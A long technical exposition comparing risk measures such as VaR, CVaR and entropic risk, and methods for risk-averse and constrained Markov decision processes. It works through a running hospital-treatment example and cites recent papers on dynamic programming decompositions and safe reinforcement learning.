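VaR depends on where the worst share of outcomes begins, not on how bad those outcomes get. Suppose a third harm would close the hospital, and closure has a value of −10,000. VaR at 10% for the ten patients would still be −6, because there is only a 7% chance of three or more harms. CVaR would fall from −12.8 to about −7,000.

VaR can also hide a risk when someone assesses it in pieces. At α = 15%, VaR for a single patient is 1, because the chance of harm is only 10%. For two patients, the chance of at least one harm is 19%, so VaR is −6. This violates superadditivity, because VaR for the two patients together is lower than the sum of their individual VaRs, which is 2. A hospital that assessed its patients one at a time would find no risk in any of them.

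*Subadditivity re–examined* defends VaR. It finds, in theory and in simulations, that VaR passes this test in most practical applications in finance, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. VaR passes when returns are normally distributed and α is at most one half. But rare harms to a few patients are the sort of case where it fails, so this defence is not much help to the hospital.

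The better argument for VaR is statistical. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, explain that VaR is robust in a classical sense because it is insensitive to the far tail, while CVaR is not, because it is designed to capture losses there. A designer with little data about extreme results will therefore estimate VaR more reliably than CVaR. But VaR is a poor objective for a program to optimise because it ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, so the program can improve its score by moving losses there.

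CVaR at 10% ignores how good the results with no harm or one harm are, so it ranks two plans equally if they differ only in those results. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) treats this as a weakness of CVaR and an advantage of EVaR, which takes the whole distribution into account. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR also solves the problem and is easier to explain. Majumdar and Pavone recommend a class of measures that includes it. They add two axioms to the original four. One says that combining two returns that rise and fall together doesn't count as diversification, and the other says that only the distribution of returns matters. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, including the mean, which is CVaR at 100%.

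### Whether doubling the stakes should double the risk

Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four axioms. Majumdar and Pavone defend it by saying that multiplying all costs by a constant just changes the units. Föllmer and Weber object that it makes any acceptable position acceptable at a million times the size, which is questionable in finance. They prefer a set of axioms that drops homogeneity but keeps the benefit of diversification. The entropic measure satisfies these weaker axioms.

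Under the entropic measure, scaling up the outcomes can change the decision. At β = 0.05, one use of the treatment is worth +0.04, but if both the benefit and the loss doubled, it would be worth −0.31 and the hospital would refuse it. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) treats this dependence on scale as a limitation and prefers EVaR partly for that reason.

Recording the same results in cents instead of dollars shouldn't change a decision, and it doesn't if the designer also divides β by 100. Raising the real stakes a hundredfold is different because a cautious person may well refuse the larger bet. The practical danger is that somebody rescales the rewards, as machine learning engineers often do, and forgets to adjust β.

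Föllmer and Weber cite a classical result by Bruno de Finetti, which implies that the mean and the entropic measures are the only translation-invariant measures that are also the certainty equivalent of some utility function. Someone who accepts expected utility and translation invariance therefore only has to choose β. The coherent measures CVaR and EVaR depart from expected utility, and it is disputed whether doing so is rational.

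### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

Every coherent measure has a second description. There is a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope, and the measure is the lowest expected return that any distribution in the set gives. For CVaR the set is simple. If P(ω) is the probability of outcome ω,

CVaR_α(G) = min E_Q[G] over all distributions Q with Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α

So one may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. With α = 10%, the change that is worst for the hospital is to multiply the probability of every result with three or more harms by ten, which brings their combined probability to 70%, and put the other 30% on two harms. The expected return is then −12.8.

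The entropic measures replace the cap with a distance. Relative entropy, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], measures how far Q is from P. The entropic risk measure is

ERM_β(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

so any distribution is allowed, but a distant one adds a penalty. For EVaR, as *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) describes it, every distribution within a distance of log(1/α) counts fully and no others count. The worst one for the hospital at α = 10% keeps the patients independent and raises p from 0.1 to 0.352, and ten uses then have an expected return of −18.2.

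A risk measure gives only limited protection against ignorance of the model. Majumdar and Pavone describe robustness to an uncertain distribution as a by-product of coherence, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the connection between risk-averse and robust MDPs well known. The mathematics is right. CVaR is a lower bound on the expected return under any distribution inside the envelope, but nothing ensures that the envelope contains the models the hospital should worry about.

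In the treatment example it fits them badly. The distribution that attains CVaR assigns zero probability to fewer than two harms, which cannot happen for any p below 1 if patients are independent. The envelope also excludes p = 0.2, because that value makes exactly five harms almost 18 times as likely as p = 0.1 does, and the limit is ten. If p were really 0.5, the expected return would be −30, far below the supposed worst case.

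The size of the envelope also depends on α, which expresses a preference, not the amount of evidence. A hospital that estimated p = 0.1 from 20 patients would have the same envelope as one that estimated it from 20,000 with the same α. A set that represented ignorance would shrink as the data grew.

### The highest risk each measure accepts

One way to see what α or β means is to work out the highest known p at which treating everyone is still at least as good as treating nobody:

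| Measure | 1 patient | 10 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| VaR, α = 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 11% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 1.25% | 2.4% | 11% |

Using CVaR at 10% leads to extremely cautious decisions for one patient and almost risk-neutral decisions for a thousand, because good and bad luck average out in a large programme. As the number of patients grows, VaR first becomes stricter and then more lenient, and there is no good reason for it to become stricter.

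The entropic limits are the same for any number of patients. As Föllmer and Weber point out, the entropic measure of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their entropic measures, so a use worth −0.16 in a programme of one patient makes a programme of 1,000 worth −156. Yet with p = 0.1, the larger programme has an expected return of 200 and less than a 1% chance of a loss. Its value is negative at β = 0.1 because exp(−βG) becomes enormous when G is a loss of several hundred. The sensible correction is to choose β to suit the size of the whole programme. An organisation that treats a thousand patients can usually absorb larger losses than one that treats ten, so its β should be lower.

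### Where α or β can come from

Sometimes a regulator sets the measure and its level. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. The level went from 1% to 2.5%. For a normally distributed return, the old and new measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, so the change mattered mainly for returns with heavier tails. A common standard makes banks comparable and stops each one from picking a convenient α, but a level set for banks won't necessarily suit a hospital.

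The choice of risk measure can also be based on the preferences of the people affected. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people judge risks in the same field. A simpler way is to ask them what risk they would accept. If doctors and patients value a harm at −8 and would accept the treatment only up to a p of 8.6%, they have in effect chosen β = 0.1.

One answer isn't enough to set β, because the same value will apply to other choices. Suppose another treatment has the same benefit of 1 but a harm ten times as serious, worth −80. Expected return accepts it up to a risk of 1 in 80. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 1 in 28,000. If the people who gave the first answer find that absurd, no value of β will fit both of their answers, and the designer should consider a different kind of measure. People's answers can also be inconsistent in ways they would want to correct,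 so it is worth showing them such consequences before fixing β.

The third approach is to vary the parameter and see when the decision changes. For ten patients and p = 0.1, CVaR is −23.4 at α = 1%, −12.8 at 10% and −3.6 at 50%, reaching 0 only at 80%. The decision is therefore the same whether α is 5% or 10%. The choice of measure matters far more, because under the entropic measure the programme is acceptable for any β below 0.061. Under a weighted average of the mean and CVaR at 10%, the programme is rejected once CVaR has more than about 14% of the weight.

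Föllmer and Weber describe the index of riskiness that Aumann and Serrano proposed in 2008, which is 1 divided by the break-even value of β. For the treatment, that value is 0.061 and the index is about 16, whatever the number of patients. People can use the index to rank gambles without choosing β, but to decide whether to accept a gamble, they still have to compare its break-even value with their own aversion to risk.

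### The objection that the parameter is arbitrary

None of this proves that α should be 10% or β should be 0.05. The axioms rule out some measures but leave infinitely many others. Prashanth and Fu write that the better formulation depends on both the problem and the people solving it. A team that has already decided to go ahead can abuse this freedom by looking for a level at which its plan is acceptable.

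But choosing expected return also sets a level of risk aversion, at β = 0 or α = 100%. A hospital that uses it has decided to accept a 12.5% risk of serious harm for each benefit of 1, and it needs to defend that number as much as it would 8.6%. Convenience is also becoming a weaker reason to choose any particular measure. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) presents a single learning method that covers variance, CVaR and EVaR.

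The best protection against abuse is to fix the measure and its parameter before comparing plans, and to publish them as a limit that a doctor or patient can understand, such as the highest acceptable p. This also shows how much the decision depends on the claim that p is known. With β = 0.05, the hospital should treat at p = 10% and refuse at p = 10.5%, but it would need records of well over ten thousand patients to tell those values apart with confidence.

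## Computing a risk-averse policy

A hospital that has chosen CVaR at 10% can easily score a given plan, but finding the best plan is harder. If the objective were expected return, a designer could find it by solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last patient. The same procedure can miss the best plan under most other risk measures, including CVaR, with the entropic measure the main exception. For the others, the designer has to enlarge the state, change the objective or accept an approximate search.

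### A plan that stops looking best halfway through

Solving backwards relies on an average of averages being the overall average. CVaR lacks this property, and *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example of the resulting error. At each step, a program can either lose 5 for certain or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The objective is static CVaR at 10%, meaning that CVaR applies once, to the total over both steps.

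Gambling twice gives 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 1% chance of −20 and half of the 18% chance of 90, so CVaR is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79, which no other plan exceeds. The paper prints 7.9 because it leaves out the division by 0.1.

Solving backwards misses this plan. At the second step, the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the sure loss has a CVaR of −5, so the procedure picks the sure loss. With that choice fixed, gambling at the first step gives a total of 95 or −15 and a CVaR of −15, while the sure loss gives −10. The procedure therefore takes the sure loss at both steps.

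Someone who starts with the best plan runs into the same conflict. After the first gamble, whether it won or lost, the remaining gamble has a lower CVaR than the sure loss, so the original plan no longer looks best. Economists call this time inconsistency. It happens because losing both gambles initially has a 1-in-100 chance and makes up only a tenth of the worst 10% of outcomes, but once the first gamble is over, losing the second has a 1-in-10 chance and makes up all of the worst 10%.

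A program that recomputes its plan at every step, always with α = 10%, will gamble first and then take the sure loss. Its CVaR from the start is −15, which is worse than it would get by solving backwards and far worse than it would get by following its original plan. A designer who uses static CVaR therefore has to make the program follow its original plan, or at least store what that plan depended on.

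### The entropic recursion

Ronald Howard and James Matheson showed in 1972 that the entropic measure avoids this problem. Let Gₜ be the return from step t onward, without discounting. If the program takes action a in state s, then

E[exp(−βGₜ)] = exp(−β r(s, a)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) E[exp(−βGₜ₊₁) | s′]

The exponential turns the sum of rewards into a product, so the current reward comes out as a factor and an ordinary average over next states remains. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest entropic value that any policy can reach from s. The best policy makes each expectation on the right as small as possible, namely exp(−βVₜ₊₁(s′)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives

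Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) − (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βVₜ₊₁(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation with the average replaced by an entropic average, and solving it takes about as much computation as solving the original. In the treatment problem with p = 0.1, each patient adds the same value regardless of earlier results, so the hospital treats everyone or no one. In the two-step problem, the gamble is better than the sure loss at both steps if β is below about 0.46, and at neither step if β is higher.

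The plan stays consistent because the reward so far never affects the next choice. For the same reason, a hospital that has just seen three harms is as willing to risk a fourth as it was to risk the first.

With discounting, the recursion has to use βγᵗ at step t, because the entropic measure of γG with parameter β is γ times the measure of G with parameter βγ. If the hospital has β = 0.1 and discounts each later patient by a further 10%, it would refuse the first five patients and treat everyone from the sixth onward, because discounting shrinks the possible harm and the entropic measure penalizes risk less when the stakes are smaller. Few hospitals would want this, so it is safer to leave out discounting when the number of steps is fixed.

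### Why almost no other criterion works

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the entropic measure is a special case. They consider an idealised procedure that works backwards and stores the whole distribution of future returns for every action in every state. In each state, it keeps the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen criterion. They call a criterion "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure finds an optimal policy in every MDP with a finite number of steps and no discounting. Such a criterion must have two properties:

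- Independence (the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom): mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, can't reverse their order.
- Translation: adding the same constant to every return in both distributions can't reverse their order either.

Independence is necessary because the procedure chooses an action for one state without taking into account what happens in the others. Translation is necessary because the choice does not depend on the reward accumulated so far.

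By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a continuous criterion with the independence property ranks distributions by the expectation of some utility function u. The translation property then requires u(x + c) to rank all gambles as u(x) does. Utility functions are unique except for their zero point and unit, so u(x + c) must equal a·u(x) + b, where a and b may depend on c. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this. Therefore, the only continuous criteria that the procedure can optimise exactly are the mean, the entropic measures, and any criteria that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

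CVaR has the translation property but not independence. The objective of a hospital that gives double weight to a negative total has independence but not the translation property. The theorem doesn't cover VaR because VaR is not continuous, but Marthe and colleagues point out that it also lacks independence.

The theorem implies that distributional reinforcement learning cannot optimise every risk measure just by learning the whole distribution of future returns. The idealised procedure knows every distribution exactly and still fails because it lacks information about the past. Several distributional programs choose the action with the highest CVaR of future return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that these programs learn policies that are optimal neither for static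 CVaR nor for the version that applies CVaR at every step.

Learned distributions are still useful for evaluating a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that if a program stores each distribution as N equally likely values, its error in CVaR is at most H²D/(2αN), where H is the number of steps and D is the range of one reward. For ten patients (H = 10) with D = 8, α = 10% and N = 1,000, this bound is 4. In a test with up to 70 steps, the actual error also grew in proportion to H² but was smaller than the bound by a constant factor.

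### Borrowing entropic policies for other goals

Entropic policies take little computation to find, so a designer can find many of them and keep the one that does best on another criterion. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for this in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. As β rises, the best policy changes only at certain breakpoints, so there are finitely many policies to consider. The algorithm calculates how far β can move before the policy could change and jumps ahead by that amount. In one example, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid of β values.

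They tested the method on a shop that orders stock over ten periods with random demand. The full range of β gave 20 policies, and the table compares the best of these with other methods. A "low return" is at most a quarter of the highest achievable mean, and a nested measure is reapplied at every step.

| Policy | Chance of a low return | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 entropic policies | 1.3 in 100,000 | 35.56 |
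| Highest expected return | 11 in 100,000 | 34.68 |
| Nested measure | 154 in 100,000 | 33.80 |

The entropic policies did clearly better than the policy with the highest expected return. But a policy that could also react to the reward so far had a 6 in 10 million chance of a low return, about a twentieth of the chance under the best entropic policy. Entropic policies work well when the reward so far matters little, and Marthe and colleagues expect the gap to be small when rewards are rare and the task is mainly to reach a goal.

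### Adding the reward so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to optimise static CVaR exactly. The idea of enlarging the state is older: *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a review, traces it back to at least a 1977 paper on expected utility. Bäuerle and Ott wrote their method for costs. For returns, it starts from the formula for CVaR with a threshold z and moves the choice of policy inside:

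max CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) min over policies of E[max(z − G, 0)] }

The inner problem asks for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below z. An expected shortfall is an ordinary average, so the Bellman equation can handle it once the state contains the right information. The steps are:

1. Add a number b to the state, which starts at z and records how much return the program still needs to reach the threshold.
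2. After a reward r, replace b with (b − r)/γ, or simply b − r without discounting.
3. Set the final loss to b if b is positive and to 0 otherwise, with no losses before the end.
4. Solve backwards for the smallest expected loss W(s, b) in every state and for every b.
5. Choose the z that maximises z − W(s₀, z)/α, where s₀ is the starting state, and follow the policy for that z.

Step 4 covers all thresholds at once, so step 5 only compares numbers. The policy doesn't need to randomise, and it depends on the past only through b. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for static risk measures more generally. For VaR, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses a similar construction, in which the final step records only whether the total has passed the threshold.

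The treatment problem with two patients and p = 0.1 is small enough to solve by hand. Only three thresholds can be best:

| Threshold z | Best policy | Expected shortfall | Score at α = 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Treat the first, and the second only if the first was harmed | 0.78 | 0.013 |
| 2 | Treat both | 1.6 | −0.025 |

The score is z − shortfall/α. Treating nobody is best when α is below 78%, the middle policy is best between 78% and 82%, and treating both is best above 82%.

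The middle policy is calculated correctly, although it looks perverse. If the first patient is unharmed, the total is 1 and b is 0. The hospital has reached its threshold, so another success would gain nothing and a harm would lose 7, and it does not treat the next patient. If the first patient is harmed, the threshold is out of reach and b is 8. Every further unit then counts equally, so the hospital treats because the average value, 0.2, is positive. CVaR penalizes falling into the worst outcomes but is risk-neutral among them, so optimizing it can make a policy take more risk after a disaster. A designer should check what the policy does after bad results as well as its score.

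With ten patients and α = 10%, being able to react to results doesn't make the treatment worthwhile under CVaR. The first use causes harm with probability 10%, and the average total in those cases is at most −7 + 9 × 0.2 = −5.2. CVaR can't exceed the average over any tenth of the outcomes, so every policy that treats anyone has a CVaR of −5.2 or lower.

Bäuerle and Ott also give an interpretation in which the plan is consistent. Someone who commits to z, and updates it to b as rewards arrive, never has a reason to abandon the plan, though the implied risk level changes. In the two-patient example, harm to the first patient puts every remaining outcome in the worst 79%, so the level rises to 100%. After a success, it falls to about 77%. The two levels average 79% when weighted by their probabilities.

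The method's main drawback is the extra computation. The hospital's totals are whole numbers, so b takes only a few values, but when rewards vary finely, the program needs a grid of values for b in every state. However, *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that b is unnecessary when the only decision is when to stop and the reward depends only on the state and time at stopping, because there is no earlier reward to remember.

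Learning is also difficult because the program receives no feedback until the end. In problems without a last step, Muni and colleagues prove something worse, which is that a value of zero everywhere satisfies the equation, so a learning program can settle on an answer that contains no information. Their remedy is to pay out the reduction in the shortfall at each step:

new reward = max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

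With this reward, the equation's only bounded solution is the correct one, and the error from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the grid's spacing. In the two-patient example with z = 1, a success is worth 1 to the hospital while b is at least 1 and nothing once b is 0, so the hospital stops after a success.

### Tracking the risk level, and a correction

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra variable, the risk level itself, which rises to 100% or falls to 77% in the two-patient example. The level always lies between 0 and 1, however large the rewards are, so it is easier to divide into a grid. Solving the problem once also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level. Many researchers adopted the method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists an application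 to motion planning for automated vehicles.

The method builds on a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy, if the next state is s with probability P(s), then

CVaR_α(G) = min over weights ζ of Σ ζ(s) CVaR_{αζ(s)/P(s)}(G | s)

where the weights sum to 1 and no ζ(s) exceeds P(s)/α. One can picture an adversary who shifts probability towards the worst next states. The more weight a state receives, the higher the risk level there, up to 100%. Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a method for finding policies by choosing the best action separately for each state and each level, before the adversary minimises over the weights.

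Hau and colleagues showed with a one-decision example that this step can fail. At α = 0.5, a program starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the program can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The true optimum is therefore 0.

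Let w be the adversary's weight on state 1. The two policies then have these values:

- Sure 0: 10 − 10w
- Gamble: the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50

The adversary would choose w = 1 against the sure 0, for a value of 0, and w = 0.4 against the gamble, for a value of −14. But the recursion picks the better action separately for each w, so the adversary can do no better than w = 0.6, where both actions give 4. The recursion therefore returns a CVaR of 4, which no real policy achieves, because a real policy's action in state 1 can't depend on the adversary's weight. The two actions also tie at w = 0.6, so the computed policy could be the one with a true CVaR of 0 or the one with −14.

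This calculation uses exact values, so a finer grid would not help. The error contradicts the optimality claims of Chow and colleagues and several later papers. It may have gone unnoticed because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, as Hau and colleagues confirm with a new proof. The recursion can also be correct when used to choose actions, as in the two-patient example at α = 79%, where it gives the correct policy and the correct score of 0.013.

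A similar method does work for VaR, because its formula takes a maximum over the ways of dividing the risk level among the next states, and this can be swapped with the maximum over policies without changing the answer. The CVaR formula takes a minimum instead, and swapping a minimum with a maximum can change the answer. For EVaR, Hau and colleagues found that an earlier recursion was wrong even for a fixed policy. They derived one that is correct for a fixed policy, but it can still fail when used to choose the policy. Methods that track the reward so far don't have these problems.

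Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the recursion's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values are equal exactly when some set of risk levels describes the true worst case and meets three conditions: the levels give each complete run the right weight, average out correctly at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it really took. In their example, the recursion never considers the true worst case, because that case requires a level of 1 in a state where the policy took action 2, and the policy takes action 2 only at levels of 0.5 or less.

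They also show that even a perfect algorithm can't always find one policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. In their example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a level of 0.5, but the best action there is different for each starting level. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level can't make that distinction. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

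This advice applies to policies that track the level. Muni and colleagues point out that a single run of their method covers every starting level, because the policy tracks b and α determines only the starting threshold. The three rows for two patients are a small example of this.

### Applying the risk measure at every step

Another way to restore consistency is to change the objective. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduced dynamic programming equations for nested risk measures, which apply again at every step:

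Vₜ(s) = maxₐ ρ( r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) )

Here ρ can be CVaR or another risk measure, and s′ is the random next state. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal policy needs only the current state and time. The policy remains optimal at every later step because the objective is defined backwards in time. For the entropic risk measure without discounting, the nested and static objectives are identical.

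Nested and static CVaR can be very far apart. Treating one patient gives a CVaR of −7 at α = 10%, because the chance of harm is exactly 10%. Nested CVaR adds these values up, so treating ten patients scores −70, the same as the worst case, compared with −12.8 for static CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner's result for coherent measures explains the gap. They show that nested risk is the expected return against an adversary who can change the probabilities again at every step. With α = 10%, the adversary can multiply each patient's probability of harm by ten, which makes harm to all ten patients certain.

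Nested CVaR isn't the average of any fixed share of outcomes, so it is hard to explain to a doctor or a regulator. It also doesn't account for luck averaging out over many patients. At α = 10%, the treatment is acceptable under nested CVaR only if p is at most 1.25%, however many patients there are. Under static CVaR, it is acceptable for p up to 11% with 1,000 patients. The extra caution doesn't guarantee safety either. In the shop example, the nested policy had a lower static CVaR than the policy that ignored risk.

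Nested risk makes sense if each step must be acceptable on its own, for example if a different committee approves each treatment and applies the same standard. A designer who uses it only for convenience can choose a milder risk level. Under nested CVaR, the treatment is acceptable up to p = α/8, so α = 88% would reproduce the 11% limit for 1,000 patients. But choosing this level requires knowing the static answer first, at least for a similar but smaller problem.

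### Following the gradient

When there are too many states to list, designers usually give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them in small steps. For CVaR, the formula with z gives the direction of improvement. If the return has a continuous distribution,

gradient of CVaR_α = E[ (G − VaR_α) × S | G ≤ VaR_α ]

where S is the sum, over one run, of the gradients of log π(a | s), and π(a | s) is the probability with which the policy takes action a in state s. The program simulates many runs, keeps the worst share α and makes the actions in the very worst of them less likely.

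With α = 10%, nine runs in ten contribute nothing to the gradient, so the program needs a lot of data. It also learns little from its successes, which researchers call "blindness to success". *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) proposes adding a term based on VaR, which can use all the data, to speed up learning.

These methods don't in general guarantee the best policy. In *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) study expectiles, a family of coherent risk measures that weight deviations above and below a central value differently. They prove that the program converges, but only to a point where small changes to θ bring no improvement. One of the related methods they survey has been proven to reach the best policy, but only if the program knows the exact gradient instead of estimating it from simulations.

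Most of these methods also search only among policies based on the current state, which is not enough for static CVaR. In the two-patient example, such a policy could not make the second treatment depend on the first result. Giving the network b as an extra input removes this limit, but learning may take longer.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Objective | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
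| Entropic recursion | Entropic measure | Exact | About the same as for the mean |
| Best entropic policy | VaR, CVaR or chance of a low return | Best among the entropic policies only | Many entropic solutions, plus return distributions |
| Reward so far in the state | Static CVaR, VaR or expected utility | Exact, apart from grid error | The mean's, times the number of values of b |
| Risk level in the state | Static VaR or CVaR | Sound for VaR; for CVaR, only when evaluating a fixed policy | The mean's, times the number of levels, plus a search over weights |
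| Nested measure | Risk at each step | Exact for the nested objective, none for the static one | Similar to the mean |
| Policy gradient | Most measures | Usually only that small changes bring no improvement | Many simulated runs, especially for small α |

For static CVaR, adding the reward so far to the state is the best default when the computation is feasible. When it isn't, the entropic policies are a good starting point because they take little computation and the designer can easily evaluate them on static CVaR. With any method, the designer should simulate the finished policy and calculate CVaR directly from its total returns. In Hau and colleagues' example, this would have given a CVaR of 0 or −14 instead of the 4 calculated by the recursion.

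## Limiting harm with constraints

A hospital board that can't choose between CVaR and an entropic measure may still be able to say how many harmed patients it would accept. A constrained MDP uses that number as a limit on harm, which it counts separately from reward. The solution is the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit.

### A separate account for harm

The standard version, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a limit d to the ordinary MDP. The problem is then

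maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular ways to pose the problem. In the treatment example, each use would bring a reward of 1 and each harm a cost of 1, so the −8 would no longer appear in the reward.

Solving backwards with the Bellman equation doesn't work here. The limit covers the whole run, so whether the hospital can afford an action in one state depends on what it does in all the others. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) therefore uses a linear program, which is a problem whose objective and conditions are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are not the policy itself but its occupancy measure, qₜ(s, a), the probability that a run is in state s and takes action a at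 step t. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the program is

maximise Σ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a) over all t, s and a

subject to:

- Σ qₜ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = μ(s)
- Σₐ qₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) qₜ(s, a), where the right-hand sum runs over s and a
- qₜ(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition is the safety limit. The other three, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) also sets out, ensure that some policy could produce these probabilities. They require the probability of arriving in a state to equal the total probability of the actions taken there. Dividing qₜ(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

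With ten patients and a known p of 0.1, the hospital chooses xₜ, the probability of treating patient t, to maximise x₁ + … + x₁₀ subject to 0.1 × (x₁ + … + x₁₀) ≤ 0.5. The maximum is 5, so the hospital treats five patients on average.

If the limit drops to 0.45, a policy that depends only on the number of patients left, and never randomises, has to stop at four uses, because four bring 0.4 expected harms and five bring 0.5. Treating the fifth patient on a coin toss gives an average of 4.5 uses and meets the limit exactly. This is why the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that in discounted problems with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than one that never randomises. With one limit, the policy needs to randomise only between two actions in a single state, though a doctor may find even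 that hard to explain to the fifth patient.

### The price of a harm

The same problem has a second form, the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of cost:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of { E[total reward] − λ (E[total cost] − d) }

For a fixed λ, the inner problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and the Bellman equation can solve it. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) showed that a broad class of these problems has no duality gap, meaning that the second form has the same optimal value as the first.

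The multiplier λ measures how much reward increases per unit when the limit is loosened slightly. In the treatment example, raising the limit by 0.1 expected harms would allow one more use, so λ is 10 benefits per harm. The original problem valued a harm at −8, so this limit is stricter than that valuation implies.

Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty of λ = 10 fails because no fixed penalty makes five uses the only best choice. With a penalty of 10, each use is worth 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, so the hospital is indifferent between treating nobody, five patients and all ten. With a penalty of 9.99 it treats all ten, and with 10.01 it treats nobody.

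Even when a penalty selects the right policy, it does so only for one set of circumstances. If p is 0.01, ten uses bring only 0.1 expected harms, so the limit doesn't bind and λ is 0. It is also 0 if only four patients arrive. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the multiplier as a function of where the process starts. A fixed penalty keeps the trade-off between benefit and harm the same while the amount of harm varies, so keeping harm within a limit can require a different penalty when circumstances change.

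Leaving the exchange rate open can also cause trouble, because a limit alone gives no reason to avoid harms that fit within it. If the hospital knows that p is 0.2, the limit of 0.5 still allows two uses, even though each use is worth −0.6 at −8 per harm. The simple remedy is to keep the −8 in the reward and also impose the limit. The hospital then treats five patients at p = 0.1 and nobody at p = 0.2.

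### Four kinds of limit

A limit on expected deaths can allow a small chance of a disaster. A plan with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a thousand people has 0.5 expected deaths, so it passes the same limit as five uses of the treatment. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that limits on expected cost suit problems such as battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable if it is rare enough, but not collisions with people.

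Discounting makes this worse. Many learning programs limit the discounted sum of harms, so with γ = 0.99, a harm at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same harm at the start.

Wachi and colleagues distinguish several alternatives, including a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state and a limit that every possible run must meet. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds limits on the CVaR of cost, the average cost in the worst share of runs, and suggests them for side effects of medical treatment. If the hospital must fix the number of uses in advance, these are the largest numbers that each kind of limit allows:

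| Limit | KNOWN | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 expected harms | 5 | 5 |
| At most a 40% chance of any harm | 4 | 7 |
| At most 2 harms on average in the worst 10% of runs (CVaR) | 5 | 3 |
| No harm in any possible run | 0 | 0 |

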